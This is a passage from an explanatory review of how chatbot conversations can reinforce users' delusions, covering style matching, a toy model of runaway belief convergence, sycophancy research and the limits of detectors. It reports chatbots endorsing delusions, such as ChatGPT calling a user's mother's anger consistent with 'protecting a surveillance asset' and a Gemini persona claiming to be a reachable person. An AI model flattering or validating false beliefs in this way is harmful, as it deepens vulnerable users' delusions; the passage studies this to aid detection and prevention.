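Google's Gemini helped Brooks break free of the delusion. The *New York Times*, in a passage that Longreads reprints, attributes this to Gemini receiving the whole scenario in the first message, whereas ChatGPT had built it up with Brooks piece by piece. That fits the finding on self-influence, since Gemini had no earlier endorsements of its own to stay consistent with. But Gemini was a different model, and a theory may sound less plausible when stated all at once than in instalments. Sending the same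 message to ChatGPT in a new conversation, with memory switched off, would separate the effect of the context from that of the model.

### Style in the donated logs

Researchers have analysed the claims in the donated logs, but nobody has yet published measurements of how the two sides' function words or grammar changed. It is therefore unknown whether users and chatbots sounded more alike as the users' delusions grew. Words such as "spiral", "resonance" and "lattice" recur on both sides, which suggests that they might have. However, shared vocabulary can also come from a shared subject, and the researchers built their code for metaphysical themes around these words.

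Such a study is now partly feasible. Stanford University's *DelusionEval Data Use Agreement* (2026) gives approved researchers access to 725 anonymised excerpts from donated transcripts, with the text of both sides. Researchers could apply Chen and colleagues' comparison with strangers to these excerpts. But because the excerpts are a curated selection, researchers can't use them to trace a user's style from the first ordinary request to the height of the delusion. That would require the full logs. Moore and colleagues are withholding the full logs to protect the donors, and Mehta and colleagues plan to release only the yes-or-no labels. The people who hold the full logs could run the style measures themselves and publish only the scores.

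## Telling healthy rapport from runaway convergence

If researchers run style measures on the full donated logs, they will need to know what a high score means. Studies of conversations between people don't give a clear answer, because they link close matching with good conversations, with bad ones, and quite often with neither.

### Couples, counsellors and friends

The most encouraging results come from research on dating. Psychologists transcribed 40 four-minute speed dates at an American university and calculated each pair's style matching score. In 33.3% of the pairs with above-median scores, both people wanted to meet again, compared with 9.1% of the other pairs. The psychologists also collected ten days of instant messages from 86 young couples. Three months later, 76.7% of the couples with above-median scores were still together, compared with 53.5% of the rest. Matching was unrelated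 to how similar the speed daters felt or how satisfied the couples were, so it seemed to measure something that questionnaires missed.

The speed-dating percentages correspond to 6 pairs out of 18 and 2 out of 22, so a few different decisions would have changed the result. A later project tested whether matching is associated with commitment or satisfaction, using recorded laboratory conversations from 383 couples in five samples. The first sample showed the expected link with commitment, but the other four did not, and in one of them the more closely matched couples were less committed. Across all five samples, matching correlated at 0.05 with commitment and 0.10 with satisfaction, and neither correlation was clearly different from zero.

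The project didn't test whether matched couples stay together, so that finding could still be right. But the project's results count against the most obvious explanation, that matched couples are more committed. The couples also matched closely while arguing, so a high score is normal even in a quarrel. In the four samples that included discussions of a conflict, their average scores in those discussions were between 0.85 and 0.91, with little variation from couple to couple.

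People tend to like being matched. *Does It Matter What I Say?* cites a meta-analysis in which accommodation was consistently associated with positive evaluations of a conversation, and divergence with negative ones. *Exploring linguistic features and user engagement in Chinese online mental health counseling* cites earlier work linking close matching in counselling to a greater willingness to continue. Neither result shows that the person seeking help gets better. Willingness to continue is useful if the counsellor is helping, but it can prolong a delusional spiral with a chatbot.

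Friends can also be close in a way that harms them. Psychologists use the term co-rumination for repeatedly discussing the same problems together and dwelling on the bad feelings. Studies of adolescents have linked it both to closer friendships and to more symptoms of depression and anxiety. A measure of rapport could easily rate such a friendship as excellent. Friends eventually get tired or irritated, but a chatbot, as Augustin and colleagues point out, can keep exploring a worrying line of thought indefinitely.

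### When matching helps with a task

Joint tasks allow a better test, because researchers can check whether the pair got the right answer. In *Coming to Terms* (2012), Fusaroli and colleagues asked pairs to decide which of two brief displays contained a patch with stronger contrast. When partners' separate answers differed, they talked until they agreed on one. Pairs who came to share task-relevant vocabulary did better, but matching each other's language in general did not help. In *Performance in a Collaborative Search Task*, Coco, Dale and Keller (2018) make a stronger claim about the same experiment, saying that indiscriminate matching led to worse performance than moderate, specific matching.

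Selective matching helps partners compare how confident they are. If one is "almost sure" of one answer and the other "thinks it could be" another, it is hard to tell whose answer to trust. If they use the same expressions for the same degrees of certainty, they can go with whoever is surer, but this only works while their levels of confidence differ. Augustin and colleagues cite research in which people's confidence in their own judgement aligned with an AI's when they made decisions together. A user who becomes more certain because the chatbot sounds certain has lost the benefit of comparing two opinions, even though the two may sound perfectly matched.

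*Investigating Conversational Dynamics* (Fusaroli and Tylén, 2015) compared two ways of predicting how much 16 Danish pairs gained from working together on this task. One measured how much the partners repeated each other's words. The other treated the whole conversation as a single text and measured its recurring patterns, such as a routine in which one person reports what they saw and the other decides. Repetition between partners predicted performance fairly well (r = 0.50), but the patterns in the whole conversation predicted it better (r = 0.73), and adding repetition between partners didn't improve the prediction. Pairs performed best when their patterns were varied rather than rigid.

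With 16 pairs, the difference between 0.50 and 0.73 is uncertain. The whole-conversation measure also includes repetition between partners, so it doesn't isolate the effect of taking different roles. Still, the result fits the idea that good partners complement as well as resemble each other.

Matching can sometimes hurt performance. Coco and colleagues had 48 pairs of people, looking at separate screens, decide whether two pictures were the same. When the listener couldn't respond to the speaker, the two looked at the same objects more, and the more they did so, the worse they performed. When both could respond, they spread their attention over different parts of the scene. The study measured eye movements, not words, but someone who only looks where you are looking is unlikely to notice what you have missed. A chatbot that takes up only the evidence its user mentions would have the same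 weakness. Coco and colleagues also cite a study in which negotiators with higher style matching were more engaged but less likely to reach a successful outcome.

### Ordinary talk is often not convergent

Much of the early evidence that people copy each other's grammar came from controlled tasks. Healey, Purver and Howes (2014), in *Divergence in Dialogue*, looked for the same effect in two collections of everyday British conversation, with about 6,600 and 95,000 turns. They compared the grammar of each turn with that of the partner's recent turns and with a shuffled baseline. They adjusted for shared words because repeating a word often means repeating the grammar around it.

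After this adjustment, people used their partner's grammatical structures in the next turn less than chance would predict. The difference was 0.024 in the smaller collection and 0.011 in the larger, on a scale from 0 to 1. It shrank towards zero, or disappeared, over the following turns. People often reused a word to do something new with it, as when one speaker mentioned that it was Eileen's anniversary and the other replied "Oh bugger Eileen!"

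The adjustment may be slightly too strict, since some of the copying that Branigan and colleagues found depended on repeated verbs. But the result counts against a simple version of Pickering and Garrod's "percolation", because shared words and shared grammar went in opposite directions.

People can also become less alike as they talk. Partners in the telephone calls that Chen and colleagues used for comparison tended to do so, although the evidence was marginal when the researchers compared partners with strangers (p = 0.055). Chen and colleagues cite other research in which people solving a problem together grew less alike in words and grammar but closer in meaning.

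A warning system based on similarity would therefore wrongly flag happy couples and miss a user who believes everything the chatbot writes but whose messages look nothing like the chatbot's.

### Two pairs with the same similarity

A small invented model shows why similarity can't settle the question even when the measurements are perfect. Suppose a user and a chatbot each have a score for how strongly their messages express the belief that the neighbours are hostile. Zero is the user's ordinary level before the conversation. At each step, each party keeps 0.6 of its own last score and adds 0.3 of the other's:

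user's next score = 0.6 × user + 0.3 × chatbot

chatbot's next score = 0.6 × chatbot + 0.3 × user

Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap between them is multiplied by 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 at every step. Adding the equations shows that their average is multiplied by 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. So the two quickly become alike, and the belief slowly fades.

If each party instead adds 0.5 of the other's score, the gap is multiplied by only 0.1, so they become alike even faster. But the average is multiplied by 1.1, so the belief grows.

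| Step | User and chatbot, adding 0.3 | Gap | User and chatbot, adding 0.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00, 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00, 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3.00, 2.40 | 0.60 | 3.40, 3.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2.52, 2.34 | 0.18 | 3.64, 3.62 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1.05, 1.05 | 0.00 | 7.78, 7.78 | 0.00 |

By the tenth step, the gap is zero to two decimal places in both pairs, but one pair has almost dropped the subject and the other is nearly twice as convinced as the user was at the start. A researcher who recorded only the gap would see excellent rapport in both.

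The parties need not influence each other equally. Provided each keeps less than all of its own last score, the belief grows whenever

(influence on user × influence on chatbot) > (share user loses × share chatbot loses)

In the example, each party loses 0.4 of its own score per step, so the right-hand side is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. The left-hand side is 0.09 for the first pair and 0.25 for the second.

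Under this condition, influence in only one direction cannot cause a runaway, however strong it is, because the left-hand side is zero. A runaway also takes less mutual influence when the chatbot is very consistent with itself. If the first pair's chatbot kept 0.9 of its own score instead of 0.6, the right-hand side would fall to 0.04, and the same influence of 0.3 each way would be enough to make the belief grow. This is one reason to pay attention to self-influence when estimating the four paths from the donated logs.

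In the simulation by Dohnány and colleagues, the product of the user's influence on the chatbot and the chatbot's influence on the user was about 0.17. At that value, paranoia would grow if each side kept more than about 59% of its own paranoia from one message to the next.

Real conversations are messier than the model because scores have a ceiling, influence changes over time, and events outside the chat can raise both parties' scores together. An estimate of the growth factor would also have to be precise, because factors of 0.9 and 1.1 look similar over a few turns but lead to opposite results over fifty. The model still gives two things to check: whether the shared level rises without new outside reasons, and whether each side's rise feeds the other's.

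### Distance from the starting point

The most direct sign of runaway convergence is that both parties have moved far from where they began. The case histories support this, since several of the donated logs started with ordinary requests. Augustin and colleagues also summarise a review of 20 cases reported in the media, which describes users moving from everyday use to "epistemic drift", in which they gradually lose track of what is true, and then to changes in behaviour. However, these collections leave out any users who moved just as far and came to no harm.

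Learning can also greatly change what a user believes. Someone who spends a month asking a chatbot about a new diagnosis may, and should, end up with quite different beliefs. A large change is alarming only when the evidence doesn't justify it, so an observer has to know something about the subject. It is easy to judge a user's claim to have overturned physics, but hard to judge a claim that a colleague is being unfair.

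Asking where the user's reasons come from may be more practical. Augustin and colleagues describe a study by Sharma and colleagues (2026) of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. When the chatbot endorsed distorted beliefs, users built on them and sought more validation, but rarely used the chatbot to test them against reality. The study also found "false precision", in which the chatbot gave specific details about things nobody could know. A reply that puts the chance of a neighbour spying at 87% seems to add evidence, but it contains no information from outside the chat.

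A log may not show what a user believed at the start. A user could arrive with a belief they have held for years and mention it only on the third day, which would make it look as though they had adopted it during the conversation.

### Persistence and recovery

Using persistence as a criterion has some clinical support. *The Dynamics of Delusion* cites research showing that delusional beliefs are fairly common in the general population. Their clinical significance depends mostly on how preoccupied, convinced and distressed the person is. A belief that keeps returning in messages is at least a rough sign of preoccupation. In the donated logs, the estimated influence of users' own delusional messages stayed correlated for up to 10 of their messages, the chatbot's influence on users for up to 9, and users' influence on the chatbot for only 4.

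Without logs from unharmed users, nobody knows whether those numbers are unusual. A doctoral student might write about one protein for a year, and a new parent might mention little except sleep. Persistence is probably most useful as a condition for taking other signs seriously, because an observer can learn very little from a single strange evening.

Recovery after a correction could be more informative. Suppose the chatbot's score is reset to zero at the tenth step in the invented example, for instance because it checks the facts and says the neighbours seem harmless. The average immediately halves in both pairs. It then keeps falling in the weakly linked pair, but in the strongly linked pair the user's remaining belief pulls the chatbot's score back up, and within eight more steps the average is higher than before the correction. If the chatbot's score instead stays at zero, the user's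 score falls by 40% per step. A correction should therefore be judged some turns later, since a chatbot that corrects itself once and then drifts back towards the user's belief may achieve very little.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* calls for tests of whether a chatbot can recover after a harmful reply, but for real users such tests are still only a proposal. The paper's own model covers endorsements of delusions but not refusals or corrections. In a suggestive case report, Augustin and colleagues describe a patient whose psychosis returned after resuming chatbot use. However, the patient had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication, which could explain the relapse by itself.

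A user may reject a correction because it is wrong or because the chatbot delivered it rudely. Researchers would therefore have to compare corrections of similar quality across many users before treating a failure to recover as a symptom of runaway convergence.

### Style and opinion moving together

Nobody has tested whether a user caught in a loop picks up the chatbot's phrases and its beliefs at the same time, although Augustin and colleagues include linguistic alignment in their proposed "amplification spiral."

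The available evidence suggests that changes in style are a poor guide to changes in belief. The student who argued with ChatGPT about scientific introductions drifted away from its style while ChatGPT came to accept the student's position. In everyday use, the clearest drift in style is a small shift in pronouns, which has no obvious connection with belief.

Augustin and colleagues also quote an exchange from a news report that shows how hard such evidence is to interpret. A man who believed he was in a relationship with a persona of Google's Gemini wrote in panic that he couldn't reach her. The chatbot, which usually wrote at length, answered in very short sentences, including "You have reached me. I am right here." It matched his style and confirmed his belief in the same message. The harm came from the chatbot's claim to be a person he could reach, not from the short, calm sentences,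 which a good crisis worker would also have used.

If joint movement turns out to be useful, it will probably be because style and belief change in a consistent order. If users usually pick up a chatbot's special vocabulary a few days before they adopt the belief that goes with it, the change in style could give an early warning. Researchers could check this by dating the first appearance of each term and each claim in the full donated logs, with ordinary long conversations for comparison.

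### Narrowing topics

A user who once asked about recipes, work and football, and now asks only about a secret code, seems to be in trouble. Researchers could measure this narrowing with entropy, which is high when a person's conversations cover many topics evenly and low when they concentrate on a few. If a user's messages are 40% about work, 30% about family, 20% about cooking and 10% about the code, the entropy is 1.85 bits. If 90% are about the code and 10% about work, it is 0.47 bits.

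This sign is also only a proposal. Fusaroli and Tylén found that varied patterns went with better decisions, but this is at best indirect support because they measured repeated strings of language, not topics. Many people also use a chatbot for one purpose and have their other conversations elsewhere.

A measure of topic narrowing could also miss some of the worst cases, because a delusion can incorporate any topic. Stein-Erik Soelberg, the man who asked ChatGPT to examine a food receipt for hidden messages, also told it about an argument with his mother over a printer. According to reports that Augustin and colleagues cite, the chatbot suggested that her anger was "disproportionate and aligned with someone protecting a surveillance asset". A topic classifier would label these messages as food, family and office equipment, which might look like a healthy range of interests, even though the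 explanations had narrowed to a single plot. Measuring that would require tracking how often unrelated events are attributed to the same cause, which nobody seems to have tried.

### Whether the chatbot can still disagree

Of these signs, a chatbot's capacity to disagree has the most evidence behind it. Augustin and colleagues cite preliminary experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which sycophantic replies made people more certain of their beliefs. They also cite work by Dubois and colleagues suggesting that models become more sycophantic when users state beliefs with more certainty and in the first person. Together, these findings suggest a loop in which the user's certainty and the chatbot's agreement increase each other. Most of the evidence covers only half of this loop at a time, and no experiment has yet followed both halves in the same conversation for long enough to see whether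 the effect grows or dies out.

A researcher can also test for this sign without knowing what the user privately thinks. The researcher can ask the model, in a copy of the conversation, how likely the user's main claim is, and then ask a fresh copy of the model that has been given only a neutral summary of the evidence. If the fresh copy answers 5% and the copy in the conversation answers 80%, the conversation has moved the model's estimate by 75 percentage points. Unless the summary left out good evidence, the chatbot is no longer a useful check on the user.

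Counting disagreements would be a poor way to tell healthy rapport from runaway convergence. A chatbot can repeatedly object to a user's grammar while accepting the user's claim to be a prophet. Open contradiction also isn't always what a distressed person needs. Augustin and colleagues cite research on how clinicians respond to delusions in a crisis. The clinicians mainly ask what the person believes and how it is affecting them. They question whether the belief is true less often, but they don't confirm it. A chatbot that did the same would score low on disagreement and still be safe.

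### How rare these conversations are

Companies have published some estimates of how often chatbot conversations look dangerous. According to Augustin and colleagues, OpenAI reported in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With over 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. Sharma and colleagues found severe reality distortion in fewer than one in a thousand conversations with Claude, though it was much more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters.

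OpenAI's figure counts people in a week, while Anthropic's counts conversations. Suppose 1,000 people have 20 conversations each, and 20 of the 20,000 conversations are badly distorted. The rate per conversation is one in a thousand. The rate per user is also one in a thousand if all 20 conversations belong to the same person, but one in fifty if they belong to 20 different people.

Neither figure shows how often chatbots cause harm. People with psychosis or mania use chatbots for the same reasons as everyone else, and some would show signs of illness in any conversation. Detection errors also matter a great deal at rates this low, because a detector that wrongly flagged 0.07% of healthy users would produce a rate of 0.07% even if nobody were ill.

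Case reports can't fill this gap because nobody knows how many equally heavy users had no trouble. Augustin and colleagues conclude that researchers therefore can't estimate incidence, the number of new cases among a given number of users.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a company builds a detector that catches 80% of dangerous conversations (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of harmless ones (its specificity). That would be far better than anything in the published research on delusional messages. The table shows its results on 100,000 conversations as the share that are dangerous varies. The last row uses OpenAI's rate for users as that share.

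| Dangerous conversations | Correctly flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (1 in 50) | 1,600 | 980 | 62% |
| 100 (1 in 1,000) | 80 | 999 | 7% |
| 70 (0.07%) | 56 | 999 | 5% |

At one case in a thousand, about 93 of every 100 flags are wrong because harmless conversations far outnumber real cases. The detector also misses 20 of the 100 real cases. If a company applied it to 800 million weekly users at OpenAI's rate, it would wrongly flag about eight million people a week. Specificity would have to rise from 99% to about 99.92% for half the flags to be right at one case in a thousand.

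The software that labelled the donated logs would be much less reliable where delusional messages are rarer. On user messages, 67% of its delusional labels were right, and it found 80% of delusional messages. If those figures hold where 15% of messages are delusional, roughly the rate in the logs, the software wrongly flags about 7% of the other messages. If it detected and wrongly flagged messages at the same rates where only one in a thousand was delusional, about 1% of its flags would be right. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta and colleagues write that their system is not suitable for diagnosis, clinical triage, screening populations or automatic enforcement.

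Checking twice helps if the mistakes are random. If we ran the better detector on a second, independent sample from each person it had flagged, it would flag 64 of the 100 real cases both times, along with only about 10 false alarms. But mistakes usually have causes that can affect both samples. If 200 of the 999 false alarms came from people writing thrillers about surveillance, the detector would flag most of them again, and fewer than a quarter of the people flagged twice would be real cases.

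Screening a group at higher risk also helps, as the top row of the table shows. Augustin and colleagues cite case reports and reviews that describe possible risk factors, including lack of sleep, drug use, isolation, a family history of psychosis and treating the chatbot as a god. However, nobody has measured how much any of these raises the rate among chatbot users, and a company would have to collect very private information to screen for them.

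The accuracy a detector needs depends on what happens after it flags a conversation. A false alarm wastes a little computing time if the chatbot only rechecks the user's claim in a fresh context before it replies, but it could do serious harm if the company suspends the account or calls the police.

### Fiction, faith and role-play

"The angel spoke to me again last night" could come from a novelist, a churchgoer, someone playing a fantasy game or someone who is becoming ill. Mehta and colleagues warn that religious, figurative, fictional, joking and culturally specific statements are especially easy to misclassify. The errors would affect some groups more than others. For example, a detector trained mostly on secular American messages might flag ordinary prayer in another tradition, and the people affected would have good reason to feel insulted.

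Excluding everything that looks like fiction would not solve the problem, because in some of the donated conversations users seem to have started with role-play or stories and gradually come to believe them. Their wording may hardly change as this happens. A user who writes "we must warn the others" could still be inside the story, or could be about to email real people.

Signs outside the story may be more useful than the story. A novelist usually steps out of the fiction to ask for a shorter chapter or a better name for the villain. Someone who stops doing that and starts asking for the addresses of real agencies has changed how they relate to the text. A chatbot can also ask whether the user means something as part of the story. Asking is easier and more respectful than guessing, although a person who is losing track of the difference between fiction and reality may not answer reliably.

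### Who reads the messages

A runaway loop shows up only over a long stretch of conversation, so a system that looks for one has to keep and analyse far more of a person's private conversations than a filter that checks one message at a time. Mehta and colleagues point out that their statistical model needs only yes-or-no labels, so people studying the overall pattern would not have to read the text, but a person or program still has to read it to produce the labels. The labels are sensitive too, since a record that someone expressed delusions on 40 days last spring would interest an insurer or an employer.

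Mehta and colleagues warn that a company could use the same methods to profile vulnerable people, or to find out which harmful conversations keep users engaged. They recommend that any safety system include human review and a way for users to contest a decision, and that affected people and mental health experts help design it. Human review would itself intrude on privacy, because at 7% accuracy most of the conversations that reviewers read would belong to people who were fine.

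Clinics avoid some of these problems. Augustin and colleagues recommend that clinicians routinely ask patients with unusual beliefs or a first episode of psychosis about their chatbot use. They suggest asking how long and how intensely the patient uses the chatbot, how attached they feel to it, whether they have told it things they have told nobody else, and whether they stay up at night to talk to it. Transcripts, if the patient agrees to share them, can show how a belief developed from day to day. The clinician can also ask the patient which parts of the conversations were only a story. Problems are much more common among these patients than among chatbot users in general, so a worrying sign is more likely to indicate a real problem.
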